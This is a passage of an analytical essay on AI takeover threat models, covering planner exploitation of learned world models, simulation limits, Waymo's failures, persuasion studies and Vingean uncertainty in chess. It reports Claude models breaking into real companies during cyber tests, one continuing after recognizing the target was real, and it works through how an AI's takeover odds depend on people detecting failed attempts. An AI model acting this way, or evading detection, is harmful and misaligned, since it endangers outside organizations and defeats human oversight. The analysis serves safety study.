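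The shared overestimate probably comes from how Younger trained the part of the model that scores the end of a plan. It learned to predict the results of better-than-average actions in the data, so its scores were optimistic whichever planner used them. The robot also replanned at every step, whereas the agents in Tian and colleagues' test carried out long plans without new observations. The study covers two tasks, in which the planner chose only two numbers per step, and one trained model per setting. It is evidence that stronger optimization does not always increase exploitation, but it cannot show how often this holds.

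### Why MuZero's habits protect it

An older study suggests that a search can also avoid its model's mistakes by favoring actions the agent is already likely to take. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 copies of MuZero on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared each model's predicted rewards for sequences of actions with the real rewards. The models' errors were larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to play. Models from early in training were also often wrong about the better policies that the same agents learned later, which limits how much planning can improve on what an agent already does.

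MuZero's search normally starts from a learned policy that favours some moves over others. Jinke He and colleagues replaced this policy with one that gave every move an equal chance. The search then failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. In the pole task it had some success, but much less than the same search with the true rules.

The learned policy therefore saves time and also keeps the search close to actions that the model predicts well. But staying close to those actions limits what the planner can discover. When the learned policy guided the search, planning with the learned model improved on the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks, though by much less than planning with the true rules did. In Breakout, it brought no improvement. He and colleagues had also removed MuZero's usual estimate of how good a position is, so these results are about the model and don't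 show how strong the full system is.

For the first objection, this is a more serious limit than the exploitability theorem. A plan to take over a country would put an AI in situations far from anything in its training data, where its model is likely to be least accurate. The result is weaker evidence against plans made of familiar steps, such as fraud or blackmail, because an AI can learn about those from a great deal of human history.

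### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to train several models and distrust plans on which they disagree. On Wall, Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five versions of the model's predictor, which raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 61%. The method requires training and running every version, and it cannot detect a mistake that they all learned from the same data.

More generally, a planner can subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's estimated value. In the odd-plans example, a penalty of twice the typical error takes 6 points off each odd plan. The estimate for the best-looking of 1,000 odd plans then drops from about 4.7 to −1.3, and the planner goes back to its familiar plans. But the penalty can also make the planner reject good odd plans. If one were truly worth 7, its estimate after the penalty would be about 1, so the planner would usually choose a familiar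 plan worth 2.5 instead.

A penalty also works only if the planner can detect where it is uncertain, and Kim and colleagues warn that models that generate videos can make confident predictions far from their training data. Their method, CURE, estimates the model's error and checks how well the data cover the actions the planner is considering. In a simulated robot-arm task, the decisions CURE rated as reliable fell short of the best available action by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Younger found a warning signal that worked better than those in Tian and colleagues' study. His models also predicted the distance to the nearest hazard, and 93 to 98% of collisions came soon after a plan that the model had marked as unsafe. About a fifth of the episodes with his main planner still ended in a collision, because the robot had no safer alternative.

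Tian and colleagues' own remedy adds a small network that infers from the model's predicted states which actions should have produced them. A plan scores lower when these differ from the planned actions. This raised CEM's success on Wall to 76% and added at most about 3% to planning time. It brought no significant gain where the planner had been working well, and in one such case success fell from 67% to 52%.

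Errors accumulate less when simulated runs are short, but the planner then has to estimate from past experience how good the final state of each run is, and it may have no experience of similar states.

The most reliable remedy is to try the plan, or parts of it, in reality. CURE recommends trials of the actions that the data cover least. With 10,000 recordings, ten possible actions and a cap that counts each recording at most twenty times, it would call for about 50 recordings of each action. Real trials can expose mistakes that every model shares, but they take time, and some cannot be repeated. If an AI were planning an attack, people might also notice its trials. It could rehearse harmless parts, as armies do in exercises, but the parts that most need testing, such as how opponents would react, are the hardest to rehearse in secret.

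### A mistaken model can still do harm

An AI with a bad model can still cause harm. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that a model may contain everything an agent needs for its task but lack a fact the agent needs to act safely. In their example, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and drives into the obstacle.

A real case came to light in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, the AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. In each test, a model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a piece of secret information.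 The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the tests.

The three models interpreted what they found differently.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of company data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognized that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, and it did not stop in any of them.
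- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site. Early on, it reasoned that this would be wrong if the internet were real, but then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. The software ran on 15 real systems, and Mythos 5 took the activity of automated scanners there for part of the script.
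- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It treated the computers as simulated for most of the run, then concluded from what it found that the target was real, and stopped.

These models predicted well enough how the computers would respond, but for most of each run they were wrong about who owned them. That mistake did not prevent the break-ins and probably made them more likely, since Mythos 5 had said that the attack would be wrong on the real internet. Correcting the mistake may not be enough to stop an attack, because Opus 4.7 carried on after recognizing that its target was real.

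The disclosure shows that an agent can harm people outside its task while badly wrong about its situation. This is not quite model exploitation, since nothing in the disclosure shows a planner picking an attack because it scored well in a faulty simulation. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it found no model pursuing a goal of its own. That is the company's view of its own models, and Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) also relies on its account. Anthropic was still arranging an independent review by METR when it published the disclosure.

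These incidents did little damage and are weak evidence about whether an AI could carry out a large plan. But they are evidence against the idea that an AI must understand its situation before it can be dangerous. A planner that overrates drastic plans might attempt more of them. If an AI's model puts the chance of successfully seizing power at 90% when it is really 5%, an attempt would probably fail, but the AI may make it only because of that error.

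Failed attempts could alert people in time to step in before a worse one, but only if someone notices them. The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them only in late July. The two organizations it had reached by the time of the disclosure had not detected anything.

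## Plans that depend on facts the model lacks

Claude Mythos 5 mistook real computers for simulated ones despite good evidence that they were real. An AI can also lack the evidence altogether, in which case better planning does not help. Timothy B. Lee bases his case against simulation on facts that someone has to go out and collect.

### Lee's argument

In his essay on simulation for Understanding AI, Lee answers a reader who had compared the real world to chess. Both follow fairly simple rules, the reader wrote, and in the world's case the rules are called physics. An AI could therefore simulate the world and practise in the simulation, as AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Lee's answer, in premise form:

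1. A program that plays chess against itself practises the real game, because nothing outside the rules affects who wins.
2. A program that practises a real-world task in simulation learns the simulated task, and its skill carries over only as far as the simulation resembles the world.
3. For most important tasks, a close resemblance requires knowing the starting conditions, how people will react and how things can go wrong.
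4. Somebody has to collect those facts in the real world, which is slow.
5. So an AI cannot quickly become far better than humans at such tasks by practising in simulation.

Lee accepts that simulation works for simple mechanical tasks. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to handle a Rubik's Cube, and the skill carried over to a real hand. In OpenAI's 2019 results, the hand solved moderately scrambled cubes 60% of the time and the hardest ones only 20% of the time, and a conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The training method is also relevant to premise 3, because no simulated world had to match the real one exactly. OpenAI randomly varied friction, cube size and other properties, so the hand learned to cope with thousands of slightly different worlds.

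Lee uses an invasion of Taiwan as an example of missing starting conditions. Besides the number and position of Taiwan's troops, a Chinese war-planning AI would need to know about secret weapons, the morale of soldiers on both sides and whether the American public would support intervention. China also can't stage practice invasions to check its simulator. But human generals have to plan without these facts too. The example shows that an AI could not be sure of winning, but it doesn't show how much better than the generals the AI could do.

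Lee's example of unknown failures is a rocket. Someone may order a part that can't withstand the heat, fuel may slosh in its tank and push the rocket off course, or a step may be missing from the launch checklist. Lee argues that engineers who knew enough to build these failures into a simulator could avoid them in the rocket. His argument is convincing for the part and the checklist, but less so for the fuel, because sloshing follows from the laws of fluids. A simulator that included the fuel could reveal the sloshing even if no engineer had thought of it.

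### Known laws that take too long to compute

The fuel example suggests getting around premise 4 by simulating everything from the laws of physics, but that would take too much computation.

The smallest repeating unit of table salt is one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, which have 28 electrons in total. Suppose we divide the space around them into a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction. Each electron then has 10³ possible positions, so the 28 electrons have (10³)²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ possible arrangements. An exact quantum-mechanical description needs a number for every arrangement, which is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

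Physicists therefore use approximations. With a fast one called LDA, the computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. With a more accurate one called GW, it grows with the fourth power. If a supercomputer needs 1 minute and 100 minutes respectively for 100 electrons, larger systems take this long:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
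| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

The local density approximation (LDA) can be wrong by a factor of two about the band gap, a basic property that sets the colour of an LED, and the GW approximation can still be off by around 10%. A superintelligence would probably find better approximations, but nobody knows how much better they can get. A plan that required a new kind of microscopic machine to work the first time would also depend on many uncertain predictions, since each part would have to behave as calculated and work with all the others.

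The figures above are for materials that somebody else picked, but a designer can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing parts whose behaviour is easy to predict and leaving a margin for error. If the force needed to break a chemical bond is uncertain by 5%, a machine that applies 10% more than the estimate will still break it. Rough simulations also reduce the number of experiments needed, as when chemists use one to discard nine-tenths of their candidate materials and test only the rest in a laboratory.

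Past measurements can sometimes replace the computation. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from shapes that biologists had measured over several decades. It doesn't solve the quantum equations. Its predictions are often very accurate and sometimes badly wrong. DeepMind could not have built it without the biologists' slow work, which was already done when DeepMind needed the results.

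### Waymo since Lee's essay

Lee's main example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. When Lee wrote, Waymo's cars already crashed much less often than human drivers. But they had trouble with unusual traffic and directions from police officers, and they did not carry passengers on freeways. Lee pointed out that an accurate simulation of an officer directing traffic would have to simulate the officer's brain.

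Waymo's simulator now depends less on what its own cars have recorded. Waymo (2026) describes a version built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a huge and varied collection of videos and generates scenes a user can move through. Engineers can ask for a tornado or an elephant on the road, or replay a real drive to see what would have happened if the car had not given way. The training data came from the real world, but other people had filmed most of it for their own reasons, so Premise 4 is too strong if it means that an AI must wait for new data on each task.

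Waymo's cars do very well on city streets. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require. A separate analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

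Freeway driving has gone worse. Waymo began offering freeway rides to some paying riders in November 2025, after more than a year of tests with employees and their guests, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety regulator, lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software in June and began offering the public freeway rides again in late July.

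On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into another freeway construction zone. The next day, one tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The same month, it issued a recall over the situation in Lee's example. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, one car followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something temporarily obstructed the officer.

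Lee was right about where the difficulties would lie, but missing facts explain only part of them. Every driver knows about construction zones, and Waymo's simulator lets engineers rearrange roads. According to the recall report, the cars failed to recognize the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second cause is a mistake in priorities, which more data about the road would not necessarily correct. Similarly, being able to simulate floods did not ensure that the cars would handle them. Waymo's February announcement included a simulated flooded street, but CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

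On the first objection, one of Lee's readers pointed out a weakness in the comparison with driving. Driving a car through traffic is much harder than disabling one. A taxi service has to work almost every time, but someone who only wants to cause damage can fail often and needs to know less.

### Learning to deal with people

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) extends Lee's argument to nearly all work other than coding. He argues that an AI can't become good at most tasks without practising them, and that the data for such practice mostly don't exist. The internet is full of advice about negotiating or running for office but has few step-by-step records of people doing it. Learning from such advice, he writes, is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Even an AI that needed far fewer examples would still lack the data to learn from.

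He gives two reasons why simulation can't fill the gap. The first is that an AI that can't compare its results with reality has no way to measure whether it is improving. Even in software, he notes, maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders had accepted on one well-known test. The second reason, which he calls more speculative, is that customers and voters haven't fully decided what they want until somebody offers them a choice. If so, no simulator could contain the answer beforehand.

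Reed expects superintelligence to come through years of use across the economy, rather than suddenly from AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre. If he is right, people would get more warning. But companies already sell AI to a great many users, so the practice he considers necessary has begun, and nothing in his argument limits what it could lead to.

Persuasion is a good test of how far an AI can get without an accurate model of the person it is dealing with. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive,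 even though the experts could choose their issues, do research beforehand, practise for hours and win bonuses of £1,000.

The AIs' advantage seems to have come from giving more information faster. Coached experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message length. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

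So an AI can influence people better than experts do, without anything like the brain simulation that chaos may rule out. This weakens premise 3 for plans that need only some people to agree. The result is also what we would expect from Reed's argument, which exempts tasks that consist of text, as these conversations did. It is less informative about larger plans. Many people are already willing to give to a well-known charity, but few guards are willing to open a door for a stranger. An average over thousands of conversations is also little help in predicting how the American public would react to an invasion, since that is a single response to an event without close precedent.

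### Getting more from fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about slow data in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on their book's website. They concede that minds a thousand times faster than ours might not produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, which is only 2.5 times faster. No car could make the trip more than three times faster, because the hour in the shop remains. But they think clever planners can shorten that hour too.

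*Rereading old data.* Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, accounted for the difference, so there was strong evidence for it before astronomers took new measurements during the 1919 eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a good reasoner would not have needed to wait for the eclipse. However, in 1911 Einstein used an incomplete version of the theory and predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. He found the mistake by thinking further, which supports their view, but for four years the best available reasoning gave the wrong number. He also relied on decades of other people's observations, and no similar record exists of where Taiwan's troops are now.

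A civilization that already had rockets and precise enough clocks could have tested Einstein's theory in less than a day by putting the clocks on satellites. A faster test can therefore depend on equipment that takes years to build.

Suppose a quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time. If an AI runs 25 of them side by side and goes with the majority, it will be right about 98% of the time. That figure holds only if the tests fail independently. If the same contaminated ingredient spoils all 25 tests, the majority will be wrong.

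*Complicated tests.* An AI could also test many things in one experiment and separate the results afterwards, which makes sense if it can do a lot of thinking in the time an experiment takes. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and imagine an AI that orders a single bacterium able to produce every drug it wants to try, instead of ordering each drug separately. But the AI would have to predict that the bacterium itself would work, and biologists now have to check that kind of prediction by experiment.

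They cite the Human Genome Project as evidence that people already speed up research like this. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and scientists did most of the mapping in the last two years, with better methods and machines. But it still took 13 years, and the early work helped scientists find those methods.

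The time an AI could save depends on the plan. It could search for a weakness in software largely by computing, because it can test the real program, just as a chess program works with the real rules of chess. Finding out whether a treatment is safe over ten years takes ten years, unless someone discovers an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

### A plan for ten possibilities

Yudkowsky and Soares lastly suggest that an AI could skip the experiment by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. They point out that engineers designed the first GPS satellites to work whether Einstein's theory was right or wrong.

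Suppose engineers are sending a lander to a moon whose surface nobody has seen. They have ten hypotheses about the surface, with probabilities of 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2%. A lander that works only on the most likely surface has a 30% chance of success. One that works on the five most likely has an 83% chance, and one that works on the nine most likely has a 98% chance. Designing for nine surfaces instead of one more than triples the chance of success, even though the engineers have learned nothing more about the moon.

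This calculation assumes that the true surface is on the list and that handling more surfaces has no drawbacks. The table shows what happens without each assumption. In the last column, each surface the lander can handle requires an extra part with a 5% chance of failing, and any failure ruins the landing.

| Surfaces the lander can handle | List complete | 20% chance that the true surface isn't listed | List complete, but parts can fail |
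|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% | 29% |
| 5 | 83% | 66% | 64% |
| 9 | 98% | 78% | 62% |

If parts can fail, the best lander handles six surfaces and succeeds 65% of the time, and equipping it for more lowers that rate. Some surfaces also call for opposite designs. A heavy lander might sink into dust, while a light one might bounce off ice.

An incomplete list is the more serious problem, because the engineers may not know that it is incomplete. They would believe that their best lander had a 98% chance of success when it had 78%, and thinking harder about the ten listed surfaces would not reveal the error. Lee's rocket fails for this reason. General-purpose precautions, such as spare fuel and a camera for checking the ground before landing, can help even with surfaces nobody imagined. But unlike a moon, human opponents who learned of an AI's plan could look for a response it had not prepared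 for.

### One attempt or many

Waymo could recover from being wrong about construction zones by stopping the service, changing the software and trying again. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast software with space probes. Programmers release a product that doesn't quite work and fix whatever breaks. A probe is too expensive for that, so its engineers spend years getting it right and fit it with general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth if they later think of a new experiment.

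Space probes show that a complicated plan can work the first time in a place nobody has visited. The designers of the European probe Huygens, which reached Saturn's moon Titan in 2005, did not know whether it would land on solid ground or in liquid, so they equipped it for both. Somebody also left out a command to switch on one of the two receivers for its signals, like the missing checklist step in Lee's rocket example. About half the pictures were lost, but the second receiver saved the rest. Still, Huygens benefited from decades of earlier missions, many of which failed. A first attempt is much more likely to succeed if most of its steps have been done before.

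Most large hostile plans would combine steps an AI could practise, such as fraud, with steps it could not, such as an open attack on a government. Lee's argument is therefore strongest for the final, public steps. It is weaker for the long preparation, in which an AI might gather enough money, access and allies to carry out the final step without a precise forecast.

How much the chance to retry is worth depends on whether failures give the AI away. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others. Ten attempts then give an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose that each failed attempt has a probability *d* of leading people to discover the AI and shut it down, and that otherwise it keeps trying. Its chance of eventual success is

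0.2 / (1 − 0.8(1 − *d*)).

The AI's chance of success is 71% if people notice one failure in ten, 45% if they notice three in ten, and 24% if they notice eight in ten, which is hardly more than it would have with a single attempt. Its chances would be better than these figures if it learned from its failures, and worse if every attempt failed because of the same missing fact.

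## Why a stronger agent's moves are hard to predict when its success is not

Those last figures assume that each attempt has a 20% chance of success. The second objection is that nobody can make such an estimate for an agent much more intelligent than they are. Yet people can reliably estimate a chess engine's chance of winning even when they could not guess its next move. To judge the objection, we need to know why such estimates work and when they fail.

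### From a rejected story to a principle

Early in his career, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with artificially increased intelligence, and then tried to write one about the first human to get the same treatment. *Vingean uncertainty* recounts that the editor John Campbell rejected the second story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to believe that we can't extrapolate past the point where intelligences greater than our own begin. Vinge's law holds that no author can work out exactly what a smarter character would do, since an author who could would be just as smart. Authors can partly get around this by spending a week on a reply that the character thinks of in a second, or by arranging the plot so that the character's guesses turn out right.

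Yudkowsky drew a more hopeful conclusion in three essays published on successive days in October 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he compares Garry Kasparov with an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays chess too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess the move that he himself thinks is best, whichever of them was playing. But he gives Kasparov a higher chance of winning, and he would have to reconsider who was better if Mr. G kept beating Kasparov.

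Yudkowsky later helped found Arbital, a reference website that gave these ideas their names. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, could not have guessed all its moves against him, or they could have beaten him themselves. This leads to Vingean uncertainty, in which a weak opponent becomes less sure of an engine's next move but more sure of losing as the engine gets stronger.

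### Rich domains

Tic-tac-toe is different because it has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, and a child can learn a strategy that never loses. She can then predict that a superintelligence won't beat her. If she opens in a corner, she can also predict that a perfect opponent will reply in the centre, because every other reply loses.

*Rich domain* gives two conditions for a domain to be rich relative to our own intelligence. Its possible strategies must be too numerous and too irregularly arranged for us to search through all the best ones. And what we know about how the domain works must not let us easily prove that some event can't happen or some goal is out of reach.

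Chess has around 10⁴⁴ possible positions, so it meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on what counts as part of the game. Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, distinguishes logical chess, which consists only of the board and two players, from real-world chess, where a player can bribe or drug the opponent or rearrange the pieces when nobody is looking. He counts only the real-world version as rich. In logical chess we can be certain, for example, that a bishop on a white square will never reach a black one. Vinge's principle needs only the first condition, since a novice can't predict an engine's exact moves even in logical chess. The second condition matters more for forecasts of what an agent could achieve.

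People disagree about how rich the real world is. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes arguments on both sides. One is that we know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to expect that no agent, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. On the other side is the argument that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain. The physicist Michael Nielsen replied to Vinge that we can at least exclude whatever the laws of physics forbid. That excludes a faster-than-light spacecraft but still leaves many dangerous possibilities open, such as a new virus.

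### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turns the idea behind Vinge's law into a proof by contradiction. He intends it to hold even for someone who knows the AI's final goals.

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

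The supposition has to cover every decision exactly, because otherwise the person could copy only some of the AI's decisions, and line 3 would not follow. When a player in check has only one legal move, anyone can predict it without being able to play like a grandmaster. Even quite good predictions can fall short of covering every decision. Someone who predicts each of an engine's 40 moves in a game with 90% accuracy, independently of the others, has only a 1.5% chance (0.9⁴⁰) of predicting them all. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions better than chance remain possible. How useful they are depends on which decisions they miss, because the engine may win the game with one of the four or so moves that the person got wrong.

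Line 2 requires predictions that arrive in time and cover the situations the person would face. Someone who has watched an engine play the same opening a hundred times may have memorized its next ten moves, but she will still lose to a strong opponent who plays something else on move three.

The step to line 3 fails if the person has help. If she runs an identical copy of the engine with the same settings, she can predict its moves without being good at chess. Arbital's definition allows for this, because it rules out only her predicting the moves without a machine. One reader of Arbital asked whether a person could instead work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle she could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. At one position per second, she would need more than six years for each second of its thinking, and over a thousand years for a three-minute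 move. A copy is much faster, but to predict an AI acting in the world, it would also need everything the original was going to see and hear.

People can also understand a decision they could not have predicted. Few people could find the factors of 8,051 in their heads, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Chess players often see afterwards why an engine's move worked. Arbital describes a worse case, *strong cognitive uncontainability*, in which an agent uses facts that people lack, so they would not recognize that its strategy would win even if they saw it beforehand. Yampolskiy's proof doesn't establish that a superintelligence's plans would be unrecognizable in this way.

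The proof does not define "smart" exactly. A superintelligence could be smarter than any person overall and still play tic-tac-toe no better than a child. A later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), marks the result as not rigorous and adds the query "definition of superhuman?".

The proof therefore supports only the claim that people without tools cannot foresee, in time to act, every decision an AI makes in a domain where it is better than they are. Premise 2 of the second objection is correct in that form. But the proof does not cover forecasts of harm, because those are about results rather than decisions.

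### An 800-point gap

Chess shows how different those two kinds of forecast are, because the Elo system lets people forecast results from nothing but the players' ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A gap of 200 points gives 0.76, a gap of 400 gives 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 0.99. Someone who does not even know how the pieces move can therefore say that a player 800 points behind should collect about one point in a hundred games.

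Suppose a novice has to put a probability on every legal move before the engine plays. White has 20 legal moves at the start of the game, and a novice who knows nothing can give each one 5%. Later she can do somewhat better by favouring moves that look sensible. *Vingean uncertainty* describes a hypothetical second player, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random according to the novice's probabilities, so she is as unsure of RandomBlue's next move as she is of the engine's.

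She should still expect very different results. If in each position she gives a total probability of 5% to moves that lose a piece for nothing, RandomBlue has an 87% chance of making at least one such move in 40 turns (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The engine will probably make none. She gives those moves 5% only because she can't tell which moves lose a piece.

The same surprising move should therefore lead her to opposite conclusions about the two players. Suppose one available move leaves a knight where she can capture it. She thinks the move has a 95% chance of being a blunder and a 5% chance of being a brilliant sacrifice. She also thinks the engine would play it half the time if it were brilliant and once in a thousand times if it were a blunder. Her overall probability that the engine plays the move is then 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 2.6%. RandomBlue plays it with the same probability, whether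 it is good or bad.

| Who plays the move | How often, if brilliant | How often, if a blunder | Chance that it is brilliant, once she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine | 50% | 0.1% | 96% |
| RandomBlue | 2.6% | 2.6% | 5% |

If the engine leaves the knight open to capture, she should suspect a trap, but if RandomBlue does, she should probably take it, because she has learned nothing about the position from RandomBlue's move.

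She can coherently give two players the same chance of every move but different chances of winning, even though the moves determine who wins. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this is because she knows the rules of chess but not everything that follows from them. The engine has worked out more of those consequences, so its choices depend on facts about the position that she doesn't know, while RandomBlue's choices don't. If she could follow every line of play to the end, she would know which moves win, and seeing the engine choose one would teach her nothing new about the position.

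Even a very strong player can misread an opponent's play, as a novice does. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish rated itself almost certain to beat another engine, Leela Chess Zero. Leela then gave up its queen. The sacrifice looked hopeless, but it left Stockfish's pieces no way into Leela's half of the board, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

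Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that unpredictable steps leading to a predictable outcome are not special to intelligence. One wrote that a pinball's bounces are unpredictable too, yet we know it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another reader pointed out that we can calculate where the ball will end up if we know the chance that it goes left or right at each point, whereas a novice can't work out who will win from the chances she gives to each of Kasparov's moves. She also has to know that he is trying to win. A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20°C. We can predict how warm the room will be but not when the heating will switch on, because the thermostat turns it on whenever the room needs it to reach 20°C, and that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

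The thermostat comparison also shows how such forecasts fail. If the heater is too weak for the weather, the room stays cold, however well the thermostat works.

### Starting without a queen

In chess, the equivalent of a weak heater is a handicap, or *odds*, in which the stronger player starts with some pieces missing. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the ideas behind AlphaZero, to play people online at these odds. The adapted versions learned from a model of how people play, so they look for positions in which people make mistakes. An engine designed for perfect replies would have no good move in a position that should be lost.

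The figures below come from *Man and machine* and from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Each player has only a few minutes in a blitz game, while players in the Jerusalem games had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move.

| The engine starts without | Opponent | Speed | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Hikaru Nakamura, then world no. 2 | blitz | 14 out of 16 (88%) |
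| a rook | grandmasters from the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | blitz | 44.5 out of 59 (75%) |
| a rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | slow | 22 out of 31 (71%) |
| its queen (the human lacks a knight) | Felix Xie, international master | blitz | 32 out of 57 (56%) |
| its queen (the human lacks a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster, rated over 2700 at blitz | blitz | 14 out of 34 (41%) |

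Under these conditions, it is no longer safe to predict that the stronger player will win. At the time control Xiong used, the engine played more than 400 games, mostly against international masters and grandmasters, and he was the only one with a winning record. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots, estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400 would break even against the engine if it started without a rook, and one rated about 2600 if it started without a knight. At either handicap, the engine is the favourite against players rated well below the break-even rating and the underdog against those rated well above it, but nobody should be confident of the result when the player is rated close to it.

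Even a beginner has a chance against a strong chess engine if the engine's handicap is large enough, partly because a better search helps less when there are few moves to consider. In a discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in his life reports beating the engine after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. He explains that once most of its remaining pieces were gone, it had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger.

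Time also matters. Without a rook, the engine performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow games, although it moved at blitz speed in both. Kaufman attributes this difference of about 600 points mainly to the humans' extra time. But the blitz opponents were also much stronger, and the engine tends to get higher performance ratings against stronger players. It plays as if its opponents were good enough to score 50%, so it allows early draws, which weaker players accept.

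These samples are small and not very representative. Many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength. Xiong had practised in many fast games against a version of the engine that gave a full queen, and he had a losing record on his first day. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* covers many more online games but notes that its figures probably overstate the engine's strength.

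Still, the results should worry anyone who is sure that a large material advantage is enough to win. Kaufman writes that for decades it seemed obvious that a master with an extra rook could beat a superhuman engine. In Jerusalem, the humans won 5 of the 31 games. Every winner scored at least 97% on the playing site's accuracy measure, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. Experts understood the rules perfectly and knew how strong engines were, but they misjudged how much an extra rook was worth against one.

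Once people had played these games, forecasting the results became easy again. The engine scored 71% against opponents with an average rating of 2166. The Elo formula gives an expected score of 71% for a gap of 155 points, so the engine's rating for slow games without a rook is 2321. That rating is enough to forecast its next result, but still nobody could predict its moves. Before the games, the experts had lacked a measurement of the engine's strength under that handicap.

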